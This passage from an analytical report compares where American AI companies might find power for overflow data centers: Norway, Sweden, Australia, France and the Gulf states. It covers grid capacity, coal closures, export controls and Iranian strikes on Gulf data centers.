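The best-known Nordic AI project is near Narvik, in Norway's far north. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced it in July 2025 with a planned capacity of 230 MW, an ambition to add 290 MW, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a company that rents out AI chips, would build the site and co-own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian investment company. OpenAI would be one of the first customers.

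The project's ownership and tenant have since changed. Nscale absorbed the joint venture and now runs the project alone, according to ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway*, though Aker remains a major owner of Nscale. In April 2026, after OpenAI's talks with Nscale ended without a deal, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026)).

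OpenAI may still use the site. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI will lease the capacity through Microsoft. That would explain why *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still listed OpenAI as the customer in September.

Narvik will miss its original target for chips. Fenstad reports that the contractor, Hent, has contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW and plans to finish them in 2027. Microsoft's rental of the additional chips also starts in 2027 (ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). The site was still under construction in November 2026, when *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) described Microsoft's retreat from two other Nscale deals. Microsoft pulled out of one, in Britain, because late power had badly delayed the data center. Narvik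 has at least avoided the worst of that problem because it has its reservation.

Sweden's most prominent AI project is smaller. In February 2026 the French AI company Mistral said it would invest €1.2 billion in a data center at Borlänge, northwest of Stockholm, to open in 2027. AI data centers cost very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, so that sum would buy a little under 30 MW. In 2025 the Canadian investor Brookfield proposed a much larger project, a 750 MW AI campus at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm.

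| Site | Main company | Capacity | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamar, Norway | TikTok | 150 MW | Built |
| Skien, Norway | Google | 240 MW in the first phase | Under construction |
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale, for Microsoft | 230 MW | Under construction, 100 MW due in 2027 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | Mistral | Just under 30 MW (estimate) | Due in 2027 |
| Strängnäs, Sweden | Brookfield | 750 MW | Planned |
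| Hemnes, Norway | Nscale | Up to 1,000 MW | Waiting for grid capacity |

*Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026) gives the capacities of the first three sites. The first two are not specifically for AI.

No Nordic site that companies have built or started is large enough for frontier training at the scale the leading companies now plan. Phillips-Robins and colleagues already consider 100 MW too small for such training. Narvik's full 230 MW might have been enough a couple of years ago, but *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites an IEA count of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW each. Viseth wrote in June that only five data centers had reached a gigawatt, all in the United States. The Nordic sites suit inference, experiments and smaller training runs.

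The data centres proposed at Strängnäs and Hemnes could change that if they are built. Hemnes is in Helgeland, where Statnett expects a new line to Sweden to make room for about 700 MW of extra demand. Other customers have already reserved more than that, 1,000 MW. Valle (2026) points out in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that Nscale can get its gigawatt only if some of those customers drop out.

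In the meantime, Nscale is building a giant campus called Monarch in West Virginia, with its own gas-fired power plant, and has signed a six-year, $45 billion contract to supply computing from it. Fenstad notes that Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. Nscale plans to have Monarch running by the end of 2027, only months after Norway's pause is due to end.

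## Australia's planned renewables and France's nuclear exports

France has surplus electricity now, and its net exports are more than twice those of the Nordic countries combined. Australia has the sun, wind and land to produce far more electricity than it does today, but it has no power lines to other countries and exports none. It must also replace its aging coal plants, so a large AI site there would compete with the homes and factories that coal now supplies for power from new solar farms, wind farms and batteries.

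### Australia's coal plants are closing

The National Electricity Market is the grid that supplies Australia's eastern and southern states, where most Australians live. It has about 77 GW of power plants and batteries. AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026), the grid operator's ten-year outlook, lists 13 GW of coal plants that their owners plan to close by 2035:

| Coal plant | State | Capacity | Planned closure |
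|---|---|---|---|
| Yallourn W | Victoria | 1,450 MW | July 2028 |
| Gladstone | Queensland | 1,680 MW | March 2029 |
| Eraring | New South Wales | 2,880 MW | April 2029 |
| Callide B | Queensland | 700 MW | 2031 |
| Bayswater | New South Wales | 2,715 MW | 2033 |
| Vales Point B | New South Wales | 1,320 MW | 2033 |
| Loy Yang A | Victoria | 2,210 MW | 2035 |

The first three closures remove 6 GW within ten months, so 2028 would be a bad time for a company that couldn't get power in Virginia to come to Australia instead.

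Companies are building replacements quickly. About 9.1 GW of new plants and batteries reached full output in the year to June 2026, more than double the previous year's total, and AEMO counts another 40 GW as committed or well advanced. But almost half of that 40 GW is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

If those projects alone go ahead, with the usual delays, AEMO expects New South Wales and Victoria to miss their reliability standard from 2030–31. If every project with government support also arrives on schedule, the two states meet the standard until 2033–34. The second forecast looks optimistic, because new plants have recently received approval for full operation an average of about ten months later than their developers planned.

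Coal plants may also stay open longer. The owner of the Eraring coal plant once planned to close it in 2025, and Australian Museum's *Cheapest path to energy and climate goals locked in* reports that planners have moved the date for the last coal closure from 2040 to 2049 because of the Queensland government's plans. Later closures would give data centers more firm power, but not the clean power that Australia advertises.

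### What the grid operator expects from data centers

Data center developers have asked for far more grid capacity than the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) expects them to use. In 2026, AEMO counted 225 data center projects seeking 67 GW of connections. It expects data centers to use 15 TWh in 2029–30, up from 5 TWh now, and about 34 TWh in 2035–36.

Cancellations explain a good part of the gap. About 36 percent of the projects on AEMO's 2025 list have since dropped out. Among those that network companies had classed as committed, which usually means they had a connection agreement, more than 30 percent dropped out. Oxford Economics' *Surging data centre connection requests drive phantom demand for power* estimated that six of every seven megawatts in an earlier 44 GW batch of requests would never appear on the grid.

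Data centers that do open draw much less power than their connections allow. Those now operating have 2.2 GW of connection capacity and use about 27 percent of it. AEMO assumes they will use around half after filling up over five to ten years.

Those assumptions fit ordinary data centers, which rent space to many customers and keep much of their capacity in reserve. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on AI chips will want to use them heavily from the first month. One campus that actually draws a gigawatt could therefore use most of the 10 TWh increase that AEMO expects by 2030.

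The IEA puts the wait for a grid connection in Queensland at more than two years. That is reasonable by American standards, but very large sites may have to wait longer. Global Transmission (2026) notes that some proposed data centers are larger than any existing customer on their local network. AEMO's *Digital demand surge* (2026) reports that the transmission queue held 11 large projects in March 2026, most at an early stage, with a combined demand of 5.4 GW.

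Data centers could shorten the wait by making their demand flexible. So far, AEMO has seen no meaningful flexibility from Australian data centers in normal operation, because their owners put constant service first. AEMO leaves any future flexibility out of its forecasts.

USSC's *By the numbers* identifies the core problem as the timing of delivery rather than a national shortage of generation. This fairly describes Australia in 2026 but becomes less reassuring as the closure dates approach.

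### Developers would have to fund new power

In March 2026 the Australian Government published its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*. It expects developers to secure new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, pay their share of grid costs and help reduce demand at peak times. It also expects large computing companies to offer computing to Australian start-ups and researchers on favorable terms. Projects that match these expectations get priority in federal reviews.

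In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed making the energy terms legally binding. He wanted large data centers "to be net-generators, not net-users" (PV Tech's *Australia to legally require large data centres to become net-generators*). The government plans to introduce the bill in early 2027. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed the plan (PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (2026)). The territory wants to run data centers on its shale gas, which energy minister Chris Bowen said would conflict with the proposed standards (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Australia's New Data Centers Must be Majority Renewable Powered, Says Minister*).

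The federal government had softened its position by the end of August. *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (Reid, Solia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state-owned electricity company can now apply for an exception if it says it can supply a data center more cheaply than renewables can. This could help Queensland, whose government owns much of the state's coal-fired generation. *Massive loophole* (Hannam, 2026) reports that the federal government's September consultation paper then raised doubts about how firmly it would require renewables.

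A data center can take one to three years from conception to operation, whereas enough wind farms to supply it may take seven to ten, according to *Built to scale* by the law firm Allens. The firm concludes that data centers can't realistically bring their own generation from the first day. If the law lets them open before the wind farms are finished, the grid has to supply them for years while coal plants close. Otherwise, AI companies have to wait for the wind farms.

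### A 1 GW solar campus, worked through

Solar farms are much quicker to build than wind farms, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Australia among the places where solar panels with batteries could compete with gas turbines on cost. They cite a 2024 American study by Kyle Baranko and colleagues, which estimated that electricity would cost about $109 per megawatt-hour for an off-grid data center with 90 percent solar power, compared with $86 for one that ran entirely on large gas turbines. The difference is modest for a company whose main expense is chips.

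A 1 GW campus uses 24 GWh a day. Suppose a solar farm in inland Australia averages 26 percent of its maximum output over the year but only 18 percent in June, when the days are short. Four gigawatts of panels would produce enough energy for the campus over a full year, but only 17 GWh on an average June day.

Six gigawatts of panels would produce about 26 GWh on that June day. Charging and discharging batteries would waste roughly 2 GWh, leaving just enough to run the campus. The batteries need to hold the 14 GWh that the campus uses in a 14-hour night, or about 16 GWh with a margin for losses and aging.

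If three cloudy days cut solar output to a third, the campus would be about 46 GWh short. Covering that shortfall would take roughly three more sets of batteries of the same size, which would sit idle for most of the year, so a developer would probably install gas plants instead.

| Part | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 6 GW, on roughly 120 square kilometers | An average day in June |
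| Batteries | 16 GWh | A winter night |
| Gas plants | 1 GW, plus spares | Several cloudy days in a row |

The power system would cost about $11 billion, assuming round prices of $1 million per megawatt for panels, $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries and $1.5 billion for the gas plants. An AI company could afford that, since the data center would cost about $50 billion.

The gas plants are harder to avoid. They might supply only a tenth of the year's electricity, but they have to be large enough to run the entire campus once the batteries are empty. Solar power therefore saves a lot of fuel but does little to reduce the number of turbines needed, and developers have to wait years for turbines. A grid connection could replace the gas plants, or wind farms could reduce how often they run. But the campus would still need backup during long winter spells with little wind or sun, which is also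 when AEMO worries most about the grid.

The panels for this campus would equal two thirds of the large solar projects that AEMO counts as committed or well advanced on the eastern grid, and the batteries would equal about a third of the planned storage. In the third quarter of 2026, Australian developers committed a record 2.4 GW of renewable projects to construction, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia moves to legislate net-generator requirement for large-scale data centres*. At that pace, they would take more than seven months to commit 6 GW.

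A data center on the grid might need to fund much less, depending on whether it must match its consumption with renewable power hour by hour or over a longer period. Reid and colleagues raise this question, which the government hasn't settled. With annual matching, 4 GW of panels would be enough, and the campus would draw power from other generators every night. Hourly matching would require close to the full solar and battery system. The AEMC, which makes the rules for the electricity market, has separately recommended that data centers contract for firm capacity, so the cheaper option may not last.

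### Australia's AI projects

The biggest Australian AI projects are still mostly announcements. In October 2025 the Nvidia-backed Australian company Firmus said its Project Southgate would grow to 1.6 GW across several sites by 2028, starting in Melbourne and Tasmania. At full power it would use about 14 TWh a year, almost as much as AEMO expects every data center on the eastern grid to use in 2029–30. AEMO must therefore expect Firmus to finish late or build much less.

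OpenAI and the data center company NextDC signed a memorandum in December 2025 for a A$7 billion campus in western Sydney. NextDC plans more than 500 MW there and aimed to finish the first phase by the end of 2027. A memorandum commits OpenAI to much less than a lease would. OpenAI's talks in Narvik, for example, ended without a deal.

Both projects could give Australia useful inference capacity for itself and its neighbors. A gigawatt that arrives in stages from 2028 would probably be too late for frontier training, and the company would still have to find firm power during the worst of the coal closures.

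### How firm the French surplus is

France comes closest to having surplus power in the strict sense. It generated 547.5 TWh in 2025, more than 95 percent of it from low-carbon sources, according to Enerdata's *RTE reports annual 2025 balance*. Consumption was 451 TWh, about 6 percent below its level before the 2022 energy crisis, so France has reactors built for demand that hasn't returned.

France's net exports of 92.3 TWh equal a constant 10.5 GW over a year. RTE, the French grid operator, says the country exported "almost continuously", which makes the surplus much firmer than one that appears only on windy nights. The exports earned €5.4 billion, or about €58 per megawatt-hour, and an AI company could easily pay more.

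Even so, data centers could not receive all 10.5 GW, because that figure is an average and the surplus varies widely within the day and over the year. pv magazine (2026) reports that operators reduced output more often in 2025, mostly at solar and wind farms, because more hours had zero or negative prices. France has far more electricity than it needs on a sunny spring afternoon but much less to spare on a January evening, when each one-degree drop in temperature adds about 2.4 GW of heating demand.

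The surplus also varies a lot from year to year:

| Year | French net exports |
|---|---|
| 2022 | −16.5 TWh |
| 2023 | 50 TWh |
| 2024 | 89.0 TWh |
| 2025 | 92.3 TWh |

France's reactors share a few designs, so a fault in one, such as the corrosion behind the 2022 deficit, can require inspections at many others. Another such deficit would probably raise electricity prices across western Europe rather than cut power to a data center with a firm connection, but France would lose the surplus that justified building the data center.

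Neighboring countries already use France's exports. Britain took a net 22.6 TWh in 2025 and Switzerland 20.1 TWh, according to RTE's *BE 2025*. As with Norway's exports, the buyers would have to replace any power that data centers took. France also has plans for this electricity. Fossil fuels still meet 60 percent of the country's energy needs, and RTE's *Bilan électrique 2025 premières tendances* (2026) presents the abundant electricity as a chance to replace them quickly, for example by switching to electric cars and heat pumps.

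These claims are weaker than those about Norway's surplus. French consumption has been flat for a couple of years, so cars and heat pumps aren't absorbing the power quickly. Three 1 GW campuses running all year would use about 26 TWh, less than a third of the 2025 exports. France could probably supply that much with existing reactors, unlike any other country on Cohen's list of democracies except perhaps Sweden.

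### Sites with permits and power lines

France's electricity exports come from the whole national grid, so a gigawatt campus still needs a site where high-voltage lines can deliver enough power. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the French government has identified about 30 data center sites where the land permitting is already done, and four more near power stations, "allowing for almost immediate grid connection".

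This kind of preparation addresses the right problem. A closed power station leaves behind a substation and heavy lines that once carried hundreds of megawatts, and a data center can reuse much of that equipment to draw power from the grid.

The four power station sites appear to be the ones that EDF, the state-owned utility, offered to developers in February 2025. EDF put their grid capacity at a total of 2 GW, about 500 MW per site on average, so a full gigawatt may not fit on any of them. In 2025 it chose OpCore, a French data center company, to develop the one at Montereau, southeast of Paris, with several hundred megawatts planned.

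"Almost immediate" also describes only the connection. The developer still has to design and construct the buildings and install the chips, and local residents can still object. The promise is valuable because power shouldn't be what delays the project, and few other allies can offer that.

### The €109 billion and the campus near Paris

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private and foreign investment in French AI. The UAE pledged €30 billion to €50 billion of it, tied to a 1 GW campus, and the Canadian investor Brookfield pledged €20 billion. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, the full €109 billion would pay for a little over 2 GW. However, the announced total was only a statement of intent, and it included money for things other than data centers.

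That May, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, formed a venture with Mistral, Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance to build the UAE-backed campus, and raised its planned capacity to 1.4 GW. The partners later chose a site at Fouju, southeast of Paris. At full power the campus would use about 12 TWh a year, equal to 13 percent of France's 2025 net electricity exports.

The partners planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and begin operating in 2028, so the campus has no running chips as of late 2026.

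| Project | Announced capacity | Schedule or stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fouju, MGX and partners | 1,400 MW | Construction due to start in late 2026, first operation in 2028 |
| Montereau, OpCore | Several hundred MW | Planned |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, Mistral | 44 MW | Due to open in mid-2026 |

The only project in the table with an opening date before the end of 2026 is about 3 percent of the size of Fouju. France has done much better at finding power than at installing chips. A late start might still be acceptable for overflow work, since a company that can't get a gigawatt in Ohio until 2031 would presumably be glad to get one near Paris in 2029.

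Some of the French venture's 1.4 GW will go to its intended user, Mistral, which competes with the American AI companies. An American company that wants French nuclear power may therefore do better at one of the pre-approved sites than as a tenant at Fouju.

### Allies without a surplus

Several of America's closest allies have money, engineers and AI companies but no electricity to spare.

Britain's net electricity imports from France alone could power 2.6 GW of data centers around the clock. Moving overflow computing to Britain would therefore mean importing more power or burning more gas, and industrial electricity there costs about three times as much as in the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Germany is also a net importer and has one of Europe's most congested grids. Some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead.

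South Korea's grid is not connected to any other country's and is limited by its power lines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that more than half of its grid upgrades have run late in recent years, and a line meant to bring power from the east coast to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule.

Japan, which Cohen listed just after the Nordic countries, can't import electricity either. The IEA expects data centers to account for more than half of the growth in Japan's electricity demand by 2030, according to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*. Japan and South Korea both generate much of their power from gas that arrives by ship, some of it from the United States, so an American company that moved its overflow computing to either country could end up running its chips on American gas.

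## What the Gulf states offer

The Gulf monarchies have little surplus electricity in the strict sense, but they have fuel to generate more, empty land with strong sun, and governments that can order a power station, a power line and a data center at the same time. *How the Gulf can power the AI revolution* (2025), an opinion article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, sums up the offer as "affordable energy, agile policy and available capital". The UAE has gone furthest and is building what would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. In mid-November 2026 the campus still had no known operating capacity, and Iran had attacked data centers in the UAE and Bahrain during the year.

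### One owner for the land, the grid and the data center

A developer in Virginia or Norway has to deal with a landowner, a grid operator, power companies and a town, and each would rather wait until the others have committed. A utility doesn't want to build a substation for a data center that might lose its permit, and banks are reluctant to lend while the substation is uncertain.

Abu Dhabi, the emirate that hosts the campus, can make most of these decisions at once. Its government controls nearly all the undeveloped land. The state-owned company EWEC decides how much electricity the emirate buys and from which plants, and the state-controlled utility TAQA owns the transmission lines. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the AI company leading the project, whose subsidiary Khazna builds the data centers. The leadership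 can therefore choose a site, tell EWEC to plan for the load, and have the power plants, lines and buildings built in parallel before customers have signed, and no town can vote the project down. The state is left with the idle power plants if the customers never come.

The project started fast. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) dates the first land clearing to 9 June, 25 days later. By mid-November 2025, two buildings were partly built.

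Before the war, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, made the general case for the Gulf, arguing that its states have far fewer regulatory barriers than Europe and that their sovereign wealth funds can commit money without parliamentary budget approval. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also lists cheap energy and permissive siting rules among the region's advantages, though it puts much more emphasis on the risks.

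Moving a data center to the front of the queue doesn't add to the power supply, however, so a Gulf government can appear to have surplus power when it has only put one project ahead of another. If Abu Dhabi does this, another customer may have to wait, and outsiders have little way of finding out who. Norway's grid operator, by contrast, publishes figures for its queue and has to justify its decisions to a regulator.

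### The 5 GW campus and its first 200 MW

The May 2025 agreement covers a 5 GW campus on 10 square miles of desert. Stargate UAE is the campus's first gigawatt, and only its first 200 MW are close to opening. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. The agreement reserves the computing for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, which are companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that build and run the largest data centers.

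| Project | Announced capacity | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | Under construction, due by the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE in full | 1,000 MW | Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028 |
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5,000 MW | Under redesign, no completion date |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 1,900 MW by 2030, 6,600 MW by 2034 | Raising money |
| Amazon's AI zone, Saudi Arabia | Up to 50 MW | Due by 2028 |

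The first phase of Stargate UAE is running slightly late. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, published by the investment-promotion website UAE Preferred, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. By September Khazna was aiming for the fourth quarter. On 18 November Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with no operating capacity.

That listing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is a year old. Epoch's estimate of December 2026 for the 200 MW is based partly on comparing the buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman project is more than a year behind schedule.

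If the first phase opens in December, it will have taken about 18 months from the first land clearing, five months longer than OpenAI needed in Abilene, Texas. Abu Dhabi would be slower even though its government controls the land, the grid and the developer, but unlike Texas, it has faced missile attacks during construction. It would still be well ahead of allied projects from the same year, such as Narvik (due in 2027) and Fouju (due in 2028).

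Stargate UAE, if fully built, would be about the size of the largest AI data center operating today. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon and Anthropic campus in New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment. The leading American sites will probably be larger by 2028.

It is less clear how much American overflow the campus would take. The Commerce Department presents it as a regional platform, within 2,000 miles of nearly half the world's population. Khazna's strategy chief makes much the same pitch in *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy* (Al Attar, 2025). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026). This suggests the campus would run inference for customers in Asia, Africa and the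 Middle East. American companies could presumably train models on the same chips, but they would then have less computing capacity to sell in the region.

### How many chips the UAE can get

Until July 2026 the UAE could speed up its own approvals but had to wait for American ones. G42 received its first large authorization in November 2025, six months after the presidents unveiled the campus. It covered up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, half of the 70,000 that Washington approved for the UAE and Saudi Arabia together.

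That was too few for even the first phase, which should hold roughly 100,000 chips according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a company press release. Based on reported export agreements, Epoch thinks G42 or its American partner Oracle could acquire 100,000 top chips a year. At that rate, filling the whole gigawatt would take five years if later phases have as many chips per megawatt as the first, or somewhat less if newer chips each draw more power.

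A rule that took effect on 10 July makes these counts much less important. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE government and certain companies could receive AI chips without a license. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42, the Emirati company Core42, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the exemption applies only to approved entities.

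For the approved companies, the number of licensed chips no longer limits the size of the campus. Officials had argued over G42's earlier licenses, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for that debate. Nvidia's supply and the buyers' money should now matter more than U.S. licensing, at least until Washington changes the rule again.

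### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, has larger plans but has made less progress on them. The Middle East Institute gives Humain's targets as 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Humain considered its plans on schedule despite the war and was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for Saudi data centers. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 50 MW, or perhaps a few times as much if Humain borrows against it.

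American companies are still investing in Saudi Arabia, on a modest scale. Amazon plans up to 50 MW in the country's first AI zone by 2028. Microsoft said its data centers in the east of the country would open to customers in November 2026.

Humain has a harder time getting chips than G42 does. The July rule moved the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, into a favored group of countries, mostly NATO members and other close allies. Another American rule, which took effect on 19 November, restores license requirements for advanced chips going to several country groups, including one that contains Saudi Arabia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Humain therefore still depends on approvals that Washington can delay or refuse.

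It also needs a great deal of new electricity. Running 6.6 GW all year would take 58 TWh, around a seventh of what Saudi Arabia now generates. The National's *Race for AI dominance is creating competition and new global alliances* (2025) reports that the kingdom already expects digital infrastructure, heavy industry and a growing population to test its existing capacity. It is investing in renewable and nuclear power partly so that it can export more of its oil and gas. When Saudi power stations burn those fuels to supply cheap electricity, the state gives up the money it could have earned by exporting them.

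### Plenty of fuel but few spare power plants

The six Gulf monarchies generated about 756 TWh in 2023, according to the Middle East Institute, compared with about 4,300 TWh a year in the United States. Their homes, desalination plants and factories already use nearly all of it. They also lack large power exports like France's. The grid that links the six countries is used for emergencies and can carry at most 1.2 GW, roughly enough for one large data center campus.

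The UAE used 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie estimates quoted by IT Business Net. A constant 5 GW load would use about 44 TWh a year, a quarter of that total, which matches the figure in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

A quarter may be too low, because some electricity goes to cooling and electrical losses. A modern data center in the UAE draws about 1.18 MW for every megawatt that reaches the computers. The table assumes that the announced capacities refer to the computers alone and that the computers run at full power all year.

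| Load | Power including cooling | Energy in a year | Share of UAE demand in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 200 MW | 236 MW | 2.1 TWh | 1% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 1.18 GW | 10.3 TWh | 6% |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | 5.9 GW | 51.7 TWh | 30% |

The first phase should be easy to supply. The full campus would add an enormous load to a small power system, and forecasters don't seem to expect it soon. Wood Mackenzie expects all the UAE's data centers to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would exceed that if it were completed and heavily used.

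The UAE's power demand peaks in August, when air conditioners run day and night, whereas Norway runs short of firm power on cold January evenings. Many of the UAE's power plants stand idle in winter, so it has a seasonal surplus. But a data center that runs all year adds its whole load to the August peak, when its cooling also needs the most power. Solar farms can't help meet that demand at night without batteries. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, also notes rising pressure on the country's energy and water infrastructure.

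Nuclear power is the least likely way to add electricity quickly. The Barakah plant's four reactors have a capacity of just over 5.3 GW, less than the 5.9 GW that a full campus with cooling would draw, and other customers already use their output. Work on the first reactor began in 2012 and the fourth started commercial operation in 2024, so any nuclear power for the campus this decade would have to be diverted from Barakah's existing customers.

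Gas is quicker, but the UAE has less of it to spare than its reputation suggests. The six monarchies hold about a fifth of the world's gas reserves, yet the UAE imports roughly 20 billion cubic meters a year from Qatar through a pipeline under the Persian Gulf. Generating 5 GW all year for a full campus would burn around 7.5 billion cubic meters, since a modern gas plant turns about 55 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. The UAE would have to increase its imports by more than a third or produce more gas at home. New plants would also need the same kind of turbines that developers in Texas and Alberta are waiting for, though a state utility can order them years before it has a customer.

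Solar power with batteries looks more promising in the Gulf than in any of the allied democracies. In January 2025 EWEC and Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, announced a plant with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries, designed to supply a constant 1 GW. They expected it to cost about $6 billion and planned to have it running in 2027. A 1 GW solar campus in inland Australia would need similar equipment, but Abu Dhabi has sunnier winters and fewer long cloudy spells, so the plant there should need much less gas backup.

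If that plant works as planned, it will be good evidence that the Gulf can build firm power for AI at a speed few others can match. It isn't finished yet, and the full campus would need five or six such plants.

### Iran attacks the data centers

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the structures, interrupted power, and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted more than six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data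 center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted.

The attacks continued into the summer. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them, Bloomberg reports. Iran and the United States exchanged another round of strikes shortly before early September.

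An attacker can stop a data center without destroying its chips. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment often sit outside or on the roof, and losing enough of them can shut down the whole cluster. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate, a 200 MW site that stops for a month would lose nearly $400 million in revenue.

Official reassurances about damage deserve some skepticism. The investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes, according to the German broadcaster DW. This doesn't show that anyone has misreported progress at the campus, but outsiders have few independent ways to check that progress.

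War insurance has reportedly become more expensive too. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover, and insurers can raise its price quickly when fighting starts. Epoch estimates that the full Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion. If the owners insured all of it, each extra percentage point on the annual premium rate would add about $380 million a year. That's roughly six days of revenue for a gigawatt of AI computing, so a company could afford even a steep increase. It may be harder to find insurers willing to cover $38 billion at one site beside an air base.

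### The campus becomes a network

Citing six people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising the plan. The first phase would continue with some added protection from air attack. The rest would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country rather than a single campus.

Officials are considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign includes interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam them. It would probably also add blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the plan would affect the budget and schedule.

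Spreading the computers across several sites wouldn't by itself rule out frontier training, because the UAE is only a few hundred kilometers across and fast overland links are cheap compared with data centers. Each site could still draw hundreds of megawatts, though companies would generally prefer a single campus.

Building a network of sites with tunnels would probably take longer than building a single site. Each site needs its own heavy power lines, cooling system and construction camp, and tunnels take longer to build than sheds in the desert. State control of land and permits should shorten the delay, since the government doesn't have to win over each town, but it can't do much about the need for extra transformers.

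The added cost of hardening is probably bearable. Suppose the buildings and electrical equipment account for $12 billion of the $38 billion for a gigawatt, and chips and other computing equipment for most of the rest. If hardening raised the cost of the buildings and electrical equipment by a quarter, the total would rise by $3 billion, or about 8 percent. The model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies that a six-month delay costs a gigawatt site around $3.5 billion in life cycle value, so if the redesign took that long, the delay could cost about as much as the extra construction.

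Hardening also may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply, according to Brookings. Dispersing the data centers would still leave the Barakah nuclear plant, with more than 5 GW of capacity, at one site on the coast. An attacker who couldn't reach chips inside a mountain could attack the power lines leading to it.

### The governments' case

Emirati officials and companies say the plan is going ahead. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details for security and resilience. Khazna said recent events had not slowed customer demand or confidence. In June, three months after the first strikes, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) still reported that the campus would open before the end of the year.

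Some evidence supports building in the Gulf. Builders kept working on the campus through the war, after taking measures to protect workers, and the first phase is only about three months late. Washington loosened its chip rules during the conflict and cited the UAE's help against Iran as one of the reasons. Projects in peaceful places can also be delayed, since a slow approval process in Norway or Ontario can stop one for a year.

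The customers have been less outspoken. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can build the data centers and supply the electricity, but that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the projects risk becoming high-tech real estate without servers. He expects the hyperscalers to spread their data centers more widely as a hedge. A consultant to data center operators in the region found that local investors remained keen, while foreign investors were split between continuing and waiting.

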